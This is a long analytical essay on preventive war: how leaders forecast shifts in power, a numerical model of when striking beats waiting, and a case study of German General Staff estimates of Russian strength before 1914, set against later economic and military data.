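# Misjudged power trends in decisions for and against preventive war

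## What preventive war is and how forecasts enter the decision

A preventive war is a war, or a more limited strike, that a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Its leaders think they would do better by fighting now than by fighting or bargaining once the rival has grown stronger. Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, summarizes this reasoning as "better now than later" and restricts the term to military responses to an adverse shift in relative military power. Other writers extend it to cover fears for a state's prestige or for the international order, which makes it harder to say what caused any particular war. The idea is at least as old as Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

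Scholars disagree about how much the preventive motive explains. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) cites him in arguing that preventive motives matter more in practice than the fear of an imminent attack. Levy, however, knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough to cause a war by itself. He prefers to treat prevention as a motive, one cause among several, rather than as a type of war. On that view, a bad forecast can contribute to a war without being its only cause.

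A decision about preventive war still requires a forecast, because nobody can observe how strong a rival will be in five years. Leaders see barracks, budgets and railway lines, and from these they infer a power trend, the expected change over time in one state's strength relative to another's. If they misjudge the trend, they may start a war they did not need or miss their last chance to fight on favorable terms.

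### Prevention, pre-emption, windows and commitment

Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a fairly clear case of preventive reasoning. Japanese leaders expected the Trans-Siberian Railway, once complete, to let Russia exert far more power in East Asia. They also saw Russia enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, so the balance of power seemed to be shifting against Japan.

A state pre-empts, rather than wages preventive war, when it believes that an attack on it is imminent and that whoever moves first will gain an advantage. Stephen Van Evera's MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), give Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. In a pre-emptive crisis both sides may want to move first, whereas in a preventive one only the declining side wants war now and the rising side gains by delay. Leaders considering pre-emption need signs of what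 the enemy will do in the next few days, while those considering preventive war need an estimate that reaches years ahead.

In practice, pre-emption and preventive war are hard to tell apart. President George W. Bush called the 2003 invasion of Iraq pre-emption, and his critics called it preventive war. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's long-range analysts, points out that a cautious leader who thinks war is inevitable within a decade may see little difference between an attack next week and one next decade. This describes the psychology accurately, and it also explains how a doubtful long-range forecast comes to seem as urgent as a short-range one.

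A window is the period in which a state believes it can still fight on better terms than it will have later. In 1955 Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt, and Israeli leaders had limited time before those arms altered the balance. Levy recounts that they already believed a second round of war was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. In his lecture notes, Van Evera judges that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and asks why leaders so often imagine them. Lecture notes are thin support for so broad a claim, but an imagined window can do the same harm as a real one because diplomats hurry, negotiations end early, and leaders who think war would be no worse now than later take greater risks.

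The last basic term, Fearon's commitment problem, explains why states may fight even though war is costly to both sides and some bargain should exist that both prefer. A rising state can promise to behave, but no authority stands above states to enforce the promise, and once the state has grown stronger it will have every reason to break it. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it did not trust him to stop there once the islands had improved his position, and the Winter War followed. Here the concession itself would have shifted the balance of power, but the same commitment problem drives preventive war.

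### Three judgements inside one forecast

A forecast such as "They will crush us in five years" combines judgements about how strong the rival is now, how fast its strength is growing, and what it will do with that strength later. Leaders can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

Present strength is usually the easiest to check, since soldiers, ships and aircraft can in principle be counted. Growth is harder to check, and the difficulty depends on its source. An exogenous shift comes from general growth in population and the economy, which shows up in public figures. An endogenous shift comes from a decision to build particular weapons. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a government planning such a step has good reason to hide it, because a rival who could see the whole programme would threaten to attack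 before it was finished. Observability, meaning how well a state can see a rival's capabilities and its investments in new ones before they take effect, is therefore often lowest where a sudden jump in strength is possible.

Leaders have the least measurable evidence about a rival's intentions. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) says the strength of the preventive motive depends on three separate expectations: how fast leaders think they will decline, how far behind they think they will fall, and how likely they think a future war is. Levy's later article describes one way leaders confuse these elements. When they do not know how far a rival will rise, they use the speed of its rise to estimate both the chance that it will overtake them and the eventual size of its lead. They can therefore predict permanent inferiority from a few years of rapid growth, although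 that growth may have come from a single arms law or a recovery from defeat.

Fearon's model of preventive war does not depend on uncertainty about intentions. Even if each side fully understands the other's motives and neither is set on conquest, the declining state may attack because its rival will demand more once it is stronger. Levy treats expected intentions as a separate influence. The more leaders expect the rival to exploit its position, the stronger the case for attacking. The two views are compatible, as a small calculation shows.

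### A decision with numbers

A hypothetical state disputes a stake worth 100 with a growing rival. If it fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole stake and loses 10 from the war whatever the result. Striking is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If it waits, the two sides will settle without fighting and divide the stake according to the chance each would then have of winning a war. The state's leaders forecast that their own chance will have dropped to 40 per cent, so waiting looks worth 40, which is 10 less than striking.

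Now suppose the rival was growing more slowly than they believed, and the true figure was 55 per cent. Waiting would have brought the state 55, so it lost 5 by striking.

Striking and waiting break even when the later chance of winning is 50 per cent. If p₀ is the chance of winning now, p₁ the chance later, S the stake and c the cost of war, striking is worth p₀S − c and waiting is worth p₁S, so striking is better whenever p₀ − p₁ > c/S. In other words, the expected fall in the chance of winning must exceed the cost of war as a share of the stake, which here is ten points. A large forecasting error can therefore do less damage than a small one. Forecasting 10 per cent when the true chance is 45 still leads to the right decision, because both figures are below 50, whereas an error of only seven points leads to the wrong one if the forecast is 48 and the true chance is 55.

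The same figures illustrate the commitment problem. War now is worth 50 to the declining state and less than 40 to its rival, which also bears costs, so both would prefer a permanent split of 55 to 45. But both states know that if the declining state's chance does drop to 40 per cent, the rival will be able to demand 60.

The rival's intentions enter the calculation as a probability. Say the forecast is still 40 per cent, but there is an even chance that the rival, although it could press for more, will leave the state with the 60 per cent that present strengths would give it. Waiting is then worth 50 per cent, the average of the two, and the state no longer has a case for striking, even though its forecast of power was correct. If the rival is certain to press, as in Fearon's model, waiting is again worth 40 per cent.

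The estimated 60 per cent chance of winning now deserves as much suspicion as the 40 for waiting. If the true chance is only 50 per cent, striking is worth 40, no more than waiting. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that, of the five dangerous conditions he studies, only false optimism about the outcome of a war is common today in reality as well as in leaders' minds. Leaders who are too optimistic about a war this year and too pessimistic about the balance of power in ten years make two errors that both make striking now look better than it is.

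This reasoning assumes that a later settlement would reflect the later chance of winning. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fears a later attack less than the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, which is a good reason to think in terms of settlements. But how the settlement divides the stakes also matters. If the rival could bargain so hard that the settlement left the state no better off than a later war costing another 10, waiting at 55 per cent would be worth only 45, and striking would have been right. Fearon's model has this feature, since the rising state makes the demands and asks for as much as its opponent will accept.

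How one counts the cost of war also matters. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake and that the rival's chance of winning rises by Δ. To keep the peace later, the declining state must offer the rival at least what the rival could win by fighting. If leaders value the future almost as highly as the present, the declining state does better to fight at once when Δ(1 − d) > d. With d at one tenth, the shift has to exceed about eleven points, close to the ten of the simple example. Fearon instead counts the cost of war once and the worse settlement in every later period. In his model the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight leaders give to the next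 period relative to the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, and almost any lasting decline is enough for the state to attack. A forecast that the shift will be permanent can therefore matter as much as a forecast of its size. This fits Levy's hypothesis that leaders are readier to strike against permanent shifts than temporary ones.

The calculation also leaves out what a state can do while it waits, such as arming, finding allies or reviving its economy, all of which raise its later chance of winning. Bismarck compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. Levy replies that inaction is also a gamble, since nobody knows how far the decline will go or whether allies will turn up.

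### Four outcomes

Leaders can overestimate or underestimate a rival's future strength, and they can strike or wait on the basis of either error. The percentages below are the state's own chance of winning a later war, so overestimating the rival makes the forecast too low.

| | Overestimate of the rival | Underestimate of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Forecast 40, truth 55. Striking brings 50; waiting would have brought 55. The war was needless. | Forecast 45, truth 30. Striking brings 50; waiting would have brought 30. The case for war was stronger than leaders knew. |
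| Wait | Forecast 52, truth 58. Waiting brings 58; striking would have brought 50. The case for peace was stronger than leaders knew. | Forecast 55, truth 40. Waiting brings 40; striking would have brought 50. Leaders missed a real window. |

An overestimate does not always produce a needless war. If the forecast is 30 and the truth is 45, striking is still the better choice in this example. The mistaken preventive war is the opposite extreme, in which the target was not making the feared investment at all. If nothing else was shifting the balance, the chance of winning would have stayed at 60 per cent and waiting would have been worth 60, so the loss from striking equals the whole cost of the war.

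Leaders do not always act on this calculation. Levy notes that leaders must answer for a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, and that this may matter most to elected leaders. Some leaders also doubt that their public would accept a preventive war as legitimate. A government whose forecast favours striking because it overestimates its rival's future strength may therefore still hold back, for reasons unrelated to that strength.

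### Judging a forecast afterwards

When leaders wait, historians can later compare the forecast with what happened. They cannot do this when leaders strike, because the feared future never comes. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that there was one. This protects bad forecasts as well as good ones, since a leader who struck needlessly can always say that the rival would have become dangerous. The rival's performance in the war is a poor test of the forecast, because a country under attack mobilises, borrows and suffers losses in ways that reveal little about how it would have grown in peacetime. Waiting can distort the record too. An alarmed state may arm so heavily that the rival never gains its expected lead, which makes a sound warning look wrong.

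Three tests avoid part of the difficulty. One is to ask which facts were knowable at the time and whether the forecast followed from them. This judges the reasoning and leaves out luck and hindsight, but it has to allow for concealment. Before the war of 1904, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been the reason. The British, as recent allies of Japan, understood its capabilities better, so the information existed even if Russian leaders could not easily get it.

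An estimate can also be tested against the rival's actual programme, meaning what its government had ordered, paid for and built before the fighting began. Archives and inspectors can sometimes establish this even after a war, which makes it the most reliable of the three tests. But a programme is still only a plan, and armies can fall short of it. An estimate may also describe the programme correctly but be wrong about its effect, or it may be a reasonable inference from the available facts but describe a programme that did not exist.

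The remaining test is the likely course of events without war. The decision depended most on this, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Historians have to extend the pre-war trends, allow for the rival state running out of money or its politics changing, and guess how the other side would have responded. German leaders in 1914, for example, feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a war on two fronts, but historians cannot observe what would have happened by then if peace had held.

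## German estimates of Russian power, 1904–1914

Officials in Berlin respected Russian power before 1904, dismissed it after Japan's victory in 1905, and dreaded its growth in the last years before the war. William Wohlforth traced these judgements through diplomatic and military papers in *The Perception of Power* (1987), drawing much of his evidence from Risto Ropponen's *Die Kraft Russlands* (1968), an archival study of how the great powers rated Russia between 1905 and 1914. On this evidence, Germany stayed at peace when its leaders thought Russia weakest and went to war when they still thought they could win but no longer expected their advantage to last.

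### Respect and dismissal, 1904–1909

Wohlforth notes that, by most accounts, Russian power rose steadily from the reforms after the Russo-Turkish War of the late 1870s until 1904. German leaders took Russian power seriously. *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, by Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, quotes an 1880s document in which German officials expected a war against France and Russia to be a "difficult and indeed an unequal" struggle, even with Austria-Hungary on their side.

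Japan defeated Russia, revolution broke out, and the tsar's government had to send infantry into the interior against peasant unrest. In 1908 the British military attaché noted that his German colleague had an "exceedingly unfavorable opinion" of the Russian army. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who became German foreign secretary in 1910, still believed the Russians knew they had no chance in a war with Germany.

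Wohlforth places the peak of Germany's perceived power between 1906 and 1909. A government looking for the best moment to fight should have acted around then. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, did call for a preventive war in 1905. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, thinks Schlieffen probably lost his post soon afterwards because of this. The elder Helmuth von Moltke had made similar requests to Bismarck in 1875 and 1887, also without success. The General Staff planned wars but had a weak position in peacetime, and chancellors could easily reject such proposals.

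Ministers who dismissed Russia also had little reason to spend money on the army. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) explains that Russia's inability to threaten Central Europe weakened the advocates of military expansion in Berlin and Vienna.

The next opportunity came when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, against Russian protests. An extract from Wohlforth's study in *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021) includes two German reactions. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow agreed with the Austrian foreign minister that Russia was hardly in a position to act. The younger Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor and the elder Moltke's nephew, wrote to his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that such favourable conditions for war were unlikely to return. Moltke, then, already thought in 1909 that Germany had a temporary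 advantage. But Russia gave way, and Germany got what it wanted without fighting. Stevenson argues that the humiliation pushed Russian leaders towards rearmament, so Germany's success helped to produce the growth in Russian power that Moltke later feared.

### What the General Staff counted

The First Department of the General Staff monitored the Russian army. It could use reports from the attaché and the embassy in St Petersburg, budgets that passed through the Duma (the Russian parliament), and secret intelligence. From these sources it could count guns on order or money voted for training fairly easily, but they were a poorer guide to how well an army would fight.

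Zuber (2025, an extract from a 2012 article) summarises the department's findings for 1910 and 1911. The staff believed that Russia had repaired the damage of 1904–05 and that its economy was booming. Russia had converted reserve cadres and fortress garrisons into field units, which gave it six new corps, four of them in European Russia, without enlarging the peacetime army. All its field batteries would have modern equipment by the end of 1911. It had also ordered 180 heavy howitzers from the French firm Schneider, which would give it something like the heavy field artillery that the German army counted among its main advantages. Spending on practice mobilisations was to triple in one year, from 86,000 to 259,000 marks.

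For 1911 the staff counted 108 Russian divisions, made up of 74 in the 37 active corps and 34 reserve divisions that Russia could mobilise in Europe. In the eastern deployment plan of 1910–11, Germany would field 15 divisions and Austria-Hungary 48. Zuber calls this effectively two to one, although 108 against 63 is about 1.7 to one. The comparison rests on the assumptions that Russia would bring its whole active army west and that a Russian division was equal to a German one.

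Some of the evidence could support opposite conclusions. In 1910 the Russians moved garrisons out of Poland to the districts where the units recruited. This took troops away from the German border, and Stevenson describes Russia's deployment plan of that year as cautious and defensive. But Berlin noted that regiments stationed near their reservists could reach wartime strength sooner. The General Staff reckoned that the existing railways could bring the units back quickly, so it considered East Prussia no safer than before.

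The speed of Russian mobilisation mattered so much because of Germany's own war plan. Schlieffen's memorandum of December 1905, written when defeat and revolution had crippled the Russian army, gave the German army around forty days to defeat France before it turned east. Each day Russia cut from its mobilisation left Germany one day less to do this. In 1913 Moltke dropped the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, after which Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first. Part of what the staff recorded as Russia's growing power was therefore the growing fragility of the German plan. A state that planned to defend in the west might have found the same railway timetables less alarming.

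The staff seems to have made its longer-range forecasts mainly by working out when measures that the Russians had already agreed or proposed would take effect. In December 1913 France and Russia concluded a railway agreement that would allow mobilised Russian divisions to be carried to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. Stevenson's sources for the agreement are letters from Moltke to the chancellor, the first dated 15 December 1913, so Berlin evidently learned of the plan early. The "Great Programme", a four-year expansion of the Russian army, would add men and artillery over the same period. The Russian legislature gave it final approval on 7 July 1914, three days after the First Department completed a paper entitled "The Growing Power of Russia".

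According to Stein, the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be strong enough to leave Germany little prospect of victory. This date assumed that Russia would carry out its plans on time and that Germany could not match them. The staff had some grounds for the second assumption. Germany had paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes, and Stevenson judges that another round of spending would have been politically harder for Germany and Austria-Hungary than for their rivals.

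### The assessments of February and March 1914

In February 1914 the First Department issued a special estimate, *Die Kriegsbereitschaft Russlands* ("Russia's Readiness for War"). *German 1914 Evaluation of Russian Training*, an unsigned account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, reports that the estimate listed seven pages of improvements since the war with Japan. The list included the following figures.

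| Item | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Military budget, million roubles | 351 in 1903; 518 in 1908 | 635 in 1913 |
| Transport budget, million roubles | 542 in 1908 | 649 in 1913 |
| Reservists in refresher training | 320,000 in 1911 | 490,000 planned for 1914 |
| Length of refresher training | Four weeks | Six weeks |
| Men per infantry company near the border | 116 | 158 |

Russia's military budget grew by 48 per cent between 1903 and 1908 but by only 23 per cent in the next five years, while the number of reservists in training was rising by about 15 per cent a year. An officer who projected Russian strength from the reservist figures would have expected a much steeper rise than one who projected it from the budget.

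The staff's central concern was again speed. It believed that Russian line troops could now be ready to move on the fifth day of mobilisation and reserve troops by the eighth, as fast as the German and French armies, although the Russians still had much further to travel. It also worried about the "period preparatory to war", which Russia had officially introduced in 1913. During this period the Russians could quietly call up reservists, buy horses and load ammunition before announcing any mobilisation. The Germans had seen something similar during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, when Russia kept a class of conscripts in the army after their term had ended. The staff estimated that this added 400,000 men, while Stevenson puts the figure at 350,000. Weapons and Warfare infers that German planners expected a Russian attack by the twentieth day at the latest, only halfway through Schlieffen's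 forty days.

A report of 25 March on Russian training was far less flattering. Artillery batteries were supposed to hold fifteen live firings at their summer camps, but one battery held only seven in eight weeks. In an exercise, a division attacked on a front of nine or ten kilometres, although Russian doctrine prescribed three. Commanders waited for more information and then defended passively. The staff clearly thought German units were much better than Russian ones.

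The two reports are consistent, since a large army can mobilise quickly and still fight badly, but they were hard to combine into one estimate. Officers could project troop numbers and mobilisation times to 1917, but they had no comparable figures for poor leadership. This may help explain why, as Wohlforth found, most German officials in 1914 kept their low opinion of Russia's existing power while Moltke and other soldiers grew steadily more pessimistic about the future. In terms of the earlier calculation, these soldiers expected a large fall in Germany's chance of winning.

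### A model of German perceptions

Tessman and colleagues tried to reproduce such judgements with a formula. They began with the Correlates of War project's index of national capabilities, which combines six indicators, including population, iron and steel production, and military personnel. For each year from 1871 to 1914 they calculated what share of each indicator Germany, Britain, France, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia held, then averaged each state's six shares. On this raw measure Russia peaked in 1905, at 30.6 per cent of the total. Mobilisation for a war it was losing had inflated the figure. Wohlforth, by contrast, finds that the perceived balance was most disturbed in 1905 and began to recover only in 1910.

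The model converts raw shares into perceived ones on the assumption that leaders anchor on their previous estimate and adjust it too little. In an ordinary year,

perceived shareₜ = (1 − w) × perceived shareₜ₋₁ + w × raw shareₜ.

The weight w is 0.5 when Germany's own share is rising and 0.1 when it is falling. For other states, it is 0.1 when their share is falling and 0.02 when it is rising. The reasoning is that people accept good news faster than bad and revise their view of themselves more readily than their view of others. Suppose Germans put a rival's share at 20 per cent, and its true share jumps from 20 to 30 per cent and stays there. They would put it at 20.2 per cent after one year and just under 22 per cent after ten. If Germany's own share made the same jump, they would put it at 25 per cent after one year.

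After a change of regime or a major war, the model replaces the old estimate entirely with the latest data. If a state loses to a weaker opponent, the model also applies a "deflationary shock", which for four years multiplies that state's military spending and personnel by the ratio of the winner's wartime peak to the loser's. The true figures receive a weight of one sixth in the fifth year and one half in the sixth, and they count in full from the seventh.

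Much of the sharp recovery in Russia's perceived power around 1910–12, which Tessman and colleagues present as one of the model's main successes, comes from the timetable built into this last rule. If a state's true military strength stays at 100 throughout, and it loses to a state whose strength peaked at 60, its perceived strength will be 60 for four years, then 67, 80 and 100. It rises by two thirds in three years although its true strength has not changed. For a defeat in 1905, those three years are 1910, 1911 and 1912. The anchoring rule on its own would have made German leaders slow to notice Russian growth, which is nearly the opposite of what happened.

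To test the model, the researchers searched Edgar Dugdale's four-volume English selection of German diplomatic documents for references to power. For 1904 to 1913, they found 52 references to British power, of which 41 supported the model and seven were ambiguous. These are useful evidence that German leaders still felt inferior to Britain long after the two countries became equal in the raw data, in about 1904. The researchers found only 18 references to Russian power, of which 13 supported the model and three were ambiguous. That is a small sample for a claim about year-to-year changes, and it comes from translated diplomatic papers, whereas the General Staff made the most detailed forecasts. To show German alarm about Russia, the researchers rely mostly on Wohlforth and other historians, and the most striking quotations they use date from 1914, after the ten years they counted.

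They concede that their choice of weights is partly subjective but report that very different weights give similar results. This does not answer the objection about timing. The model is still a fair reason not to infer leaders' beliefs directly from industrial and military statistics. Wohlforth had already made the same point with a simpler exercise. He cut Russia's share of world power before the war from 18 to 10 per cent, to reflect how contemporaries saw it, and gave Germany the difference. This raised a standard index of the concentration of power from 0.208, close to its lowest value, to 0.244, near its average.

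### From the Balkan crisis to July 1914

Germany first responded to the adverse trend by arming. After a confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911, the government shifted its spending priority from battleships to the army, and in 1912 and 1913 it passed major laws to expand the army.

When the First Balkan War broke out in 1912 and threatened to set Austria-Hungary against Russia, German leaders still thought Russia too weak to act. Wohlforth finds this view in the St Petersburg embassy, the foreign ministry, the chancellery, the war ministry, the General Staff and the Kaiser. Moltke told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Russia was behind in reorganising and equipping its army.

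On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser met his military and naval chiefs. According to Moran (2002), in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, Moltke told them that war was inevitable, "and the sooner the better". According to the passage from Wohlforth in *Roads to the Great War*, Moltke wrote these words to Conrad. But Wohlforth appears to cite John Röhl's edition of documents on the December meeting for this, which makes Moran's version more likely.

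The meeting led to little action despite wide agreement. In an interview for Cambridge Blog's *beginning the great war* (2014), Röhl argues that the threat of British intervention held Germany back at the last minute, and that Austria-Hungary refrained from attacking Serbia once Berlin withdrew its support on 11 December. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his stronger claim that Germany had already decided on war in November and called the meeting to consider a postponement. The notes also report that the German press published articles advocating preventive war, which warned that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany attacked first. Stevenson finds the evidence for a deliberate plan inconclusive, although he accepts that German leaders were considering a general war as an option from at least 1912. On either reading, Britain and public opinion did more to delay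 a war than any new estimate of Russia. Some months later, Moltke advised Conrad against a showdown with Serbia because Germany would struggle to find "an effective slogan" for a major war.

The Kaiser gave a later date for the Russian threat than his General Staff did. In October 1913 he told the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, that Russia need not worry him for six years, because a Baltic German acquaintance had told him the tsar had ruled out war for that long. Berchtold reported the conversation the same month, so his report is good evidence of what the Kaiser said, but the tsar's words had passed through two people before they reached Berchtold. If the Kaiser believed the story, he thought Germany had until 1919, at least two years longer than the General Staff allowed.

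Much of the most quoted evidence for spring 1914 is weaker than its fame suggests. Conrad wrote in his memoirs, published after the war, that Moltke told him in May 1914 that waiting would lessen their chances and that they could not compete with Russia in numbers. Moltke also spoke that month to Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary. According to Jagow, Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, and that policy should aim at an early war. This is the plainest request for preventive war in the record, but it survives only in Jagow's account, not in Moltke's papers. Jagow probably wrote it down after Germany's defeat, when he would have had an obvious reason to show the pressure coming from the soldiers.

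Bethmann Hollweg's pessimism raises a similar problem. In July 1914 he is supposed to have said that the future belonged to Russia, which was becoming an ever greater nightmare. The source is the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler, and historians have argued over whether Riezler rewrote that month's entries. *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)* repeats the chancellor's remark that there was little point in planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. The anecdote does not establish what he weighed when he made his decision.

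Papers written at the time support a more limited account. In March 1914 Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg that the army law of 1913 was largely in force and that Germany stood in a relatively strong position. France had temporarily weakened its army by calling up two new classes of recruits at once. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the Austrian heir on 28 June, the German ambassador in Vienna reported that he was advising restraint. The Kaiser wrote "Now or never!" in the margin. The First Department finished its paper on Russia's growing power on 4 July. Moltke wrote to the chancellor about Russian railways again on 11 July, after Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened.

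In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to Bethmann Hollweg dated 29 July, Moltke (1914) pressed for German mobilisation against Russia and accepted that this would probably bring in France. By then, a lead of a few days in mobilising mattered as well as the expected balance of power in 1917, and the preventive argument had become mixed with a pre-emptive one.

### The dispute over motives

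These documents establish that leading soldiers thought in preventive terms, but it is harder to settle whether such thinking caused the war. Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, objects that some scholars call a war preventive whenever anyone in the attacking state had a preventive motive. He would reserve the term for wars in which prevention was the primary cause and other causes were absent or clearly subordinate. He also offers Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia as an alternative explanation, since Vienna had reasons to fight that had little to do with Russian railways.

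Moran agrees that German leaders wanted to act before Russia's modernisation ruined their war plan, but denies that they set out to start a world war. In his view, they wanted a local confrontation in the Balkans that would break the alliance between France and Russia, and accepted the risk of a continental war to get it. Nobody in Europe was seeking war with Germany, and German leaders knew it. By waiting, Germany stood to lose its freedom to take the offensive. If Moran is right, less than national survival was at stake, which weakens the case for gambling on a great war.

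*The New History of World War I*, a 2007 article in the journal *International Security*, offers a more direct challenge. It argues that German leaders provoked the war in order to dominate Europe, knowing that it would probably be long and bloody. On this account, the forecast of Russian growth could have influenced the timing of the war but was not the reason for it. Against this view, Germany passed up better opportunities for a war of domination in 1905 and 1909, when Russia could hardly fight. A defender of the thesis could reply that Germany's aims had grown by 1914, or that in 1909 it had won without a war.

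The preventive explanation also cannot account for the choice of July 1914 without the assassination and the opening it gave Austria-Hungary, because a deadline of 1917 would have allowed an attack in 1915 or 1916. Stevenson's judgement seems the best supported. He treats the arms race and the shifting balance as necessary but not sufficient for the war, and as a large part of the explanation for its timing. He also points out that France and Russia, which had backed down in earlier crises, now felt strong enough to risk war, so their decisions, like Germany's, depended on the trend.

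The preventive motive is well documented for Moltke and his staff. The evidence is thinner for the Kaiser and the chancellor, who had to approve the decision. The Kaiser had said nine months earlier that Russia would be no danger for six years, and the chancellor's fears about Russia are known mainly from a disputed diary.

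## How accurate the German forecast was

The General Staff's forecast for 1917 described a programme that Russia had adopted. The national accounts that economic historians have since reconstructed give much less support to the longer-range fear that Russia, because of its size, would eventually overshadow Germany altogether.

### Population and output

Angus Maddison, who compiled comparable output figures for most of the world, estimated 1913 output at 232 billion dollars in Russia and 237 billion in Germany, in 1990 prices. Russia had about 156 million people (on the territory of the later Soviet Union) and Germany 65 million, so output per head was roughly 1,490 dollars in Russia and 3,650 in Germany. Paul Gregory, in *Russian National Income, 1885–1913* (1982), estimated Russian growth at a little over 3 per cent a year. Germany was growing quickly too, and The Overshoot's essay *Russia's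 Industrialization and WWI*, which uses a later version of Maddison's data, finds that population and income per head rose at about the same rates in both countries.

Maddison's figures imply that output grew by 3.21 per cent a year in Russia and 2.96 per cent a year in Germany between 1900 and 1913. If both countries had kept to these rates, Russian output would have risen from 98 per cent of German output in 1913 to 98 × (1.0321/1.0296)⁴, or 99 per cent, in 1917 and 102 per cent in 1930. The table shows three other measures extended in the same way.

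| | 1900 | 1913 | 1917, extrapolated | 1930, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian population as a multiple of German | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Russian output as % of German | 95 | 98 | 99 | 102 |
| Russian output per head as % of German | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| German output as % of French and Russian combined | 60 | 63 | 64 | 66 |

The last row matters because Germany expected to fight both France and Russia. France was growing so slowly that Germany gained on their alliance as a whole, even though Russia gained slightly on Germany.

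Total output is a crude guide to military strength, because a government cannot spend on its military the part its people need to survive. If 700 dollars per person, an arbitrary figure, is set aside for subsistence, Russia's remaining output rose from 54 per cent of Germany's in 1900 to 64 per cent in 1913. It would have reached 67 per cent in 1917 and 75 per cent in 1930. On this measure, Russia was catching up steadily but was still far behind.

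Whichever measure is used, 1917 was not an economic turning point. Even if Russia had grown by 5 per cent a year and Germany by 3, Russian output would have been only 106 per cent of German output in 1917. At the same rates it would have reached 136 per cent by 1930, so Germany's long-range fear depended heavily on whether Russia could sustain such rapid growth.

Russia's fast growth in the last years before the war looks more like a recovery from the disorder of 1905 than a lasting acceleration. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, find that Russian output in 1913 was within half a per cent of what the trend in incomes from 1885 to 1912 would predict. Anyone who measured growth from the bottom of the slump would therefore have projected too steep a rise.

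Official figures also overstated Russia's population growth. When peasants moved to the towns or to Siberia, officials added them to the count in their new homes without subtracting them from the count in their old ones, so the error grew every year after the census of 1897. For the empire without Poland and Finland, the official total for 1913 was 159 million, while Markevich and Harrison's corrected figure is 150 million. The double counting added roughly a third of a percentage point a year to apparent growth.

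### The army and railways planned for 1917

The Great Programme, by contrast, would have changed the military balance within a few years. Luntinen's *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (1984) reconstructs it from the reports of French attachés, who saw much of the Russian army because France was Russia's ally. Russia planned to raise its yearly intake of conscripts from 450,000 to 585,000 and its peacetime army from 1.28 million men to 1.7 million by 1917. Eric Dorn Brose's arms race survey in *1914-1918-online* gives a higher target of 1.885 million.

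In 1914 France and Russia had about 2.15 million men under arms, and Germany and Austria-Hungary had 1.3 million, a ratio of 1.65 to one. If the other three armies had stayed the same size, the Russian increase would have raised this to between 1.95 and 2.1 to one, so German officers were right that the balance was shifting against them.

Very little of Russia's army expansion programme existed when war broke out. Russia planned to increase its corps in Europe from 27 to 33, but had formed only one new army corps, at Warsaw, and one rifle brigade, in Finland. Of 26 new cavalry regiments, two were due in 1914 and 18 in 1916 and 1917. The number of soldiers would also have grown gradually, because 405,000 of the 420,000 additional men were to come from enlarging three yearly intakes by 135,000 each. The army could not reach its planned size until all three were serving together.

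Historians often compare the 8,358 quick-firing field guns that Russia planned to have by 1917 with the 6,004 that Germany had in 1914. This is another mistake, because it leaves out any guns Germany would have bought in those three years.

Railways limited how fast Russia could use the army it already had. According to Luntinen, an army corps needed about 130 trains. The single-track line from St Petersburg through Riga could carry 14 military trains a day, and a double-track line could carry 32. Moving a corps would therefore take more than nine days on the single-track line and about four on a double-track line. French staff officers calculated that doubling two of the lines to the frontier would save four days.

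Russia did some of this work promptly. By August 1913 it had laid a second track on the line from Orel to Warsaw and had four tracks on a short stretch leading to Brest. The two general staffs also wanted another 5,330 kilometres of strategic line, and French lenders offered 500 million francs a year on condition that Russia build it within four years. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the Russian prime minister and finance minister, tried to substitute lines more useful for trade, and the negotiations lasted until the end of 1913. Even without further delays, Russia would probably have finished the strategic network in 1918 rather than 1917.

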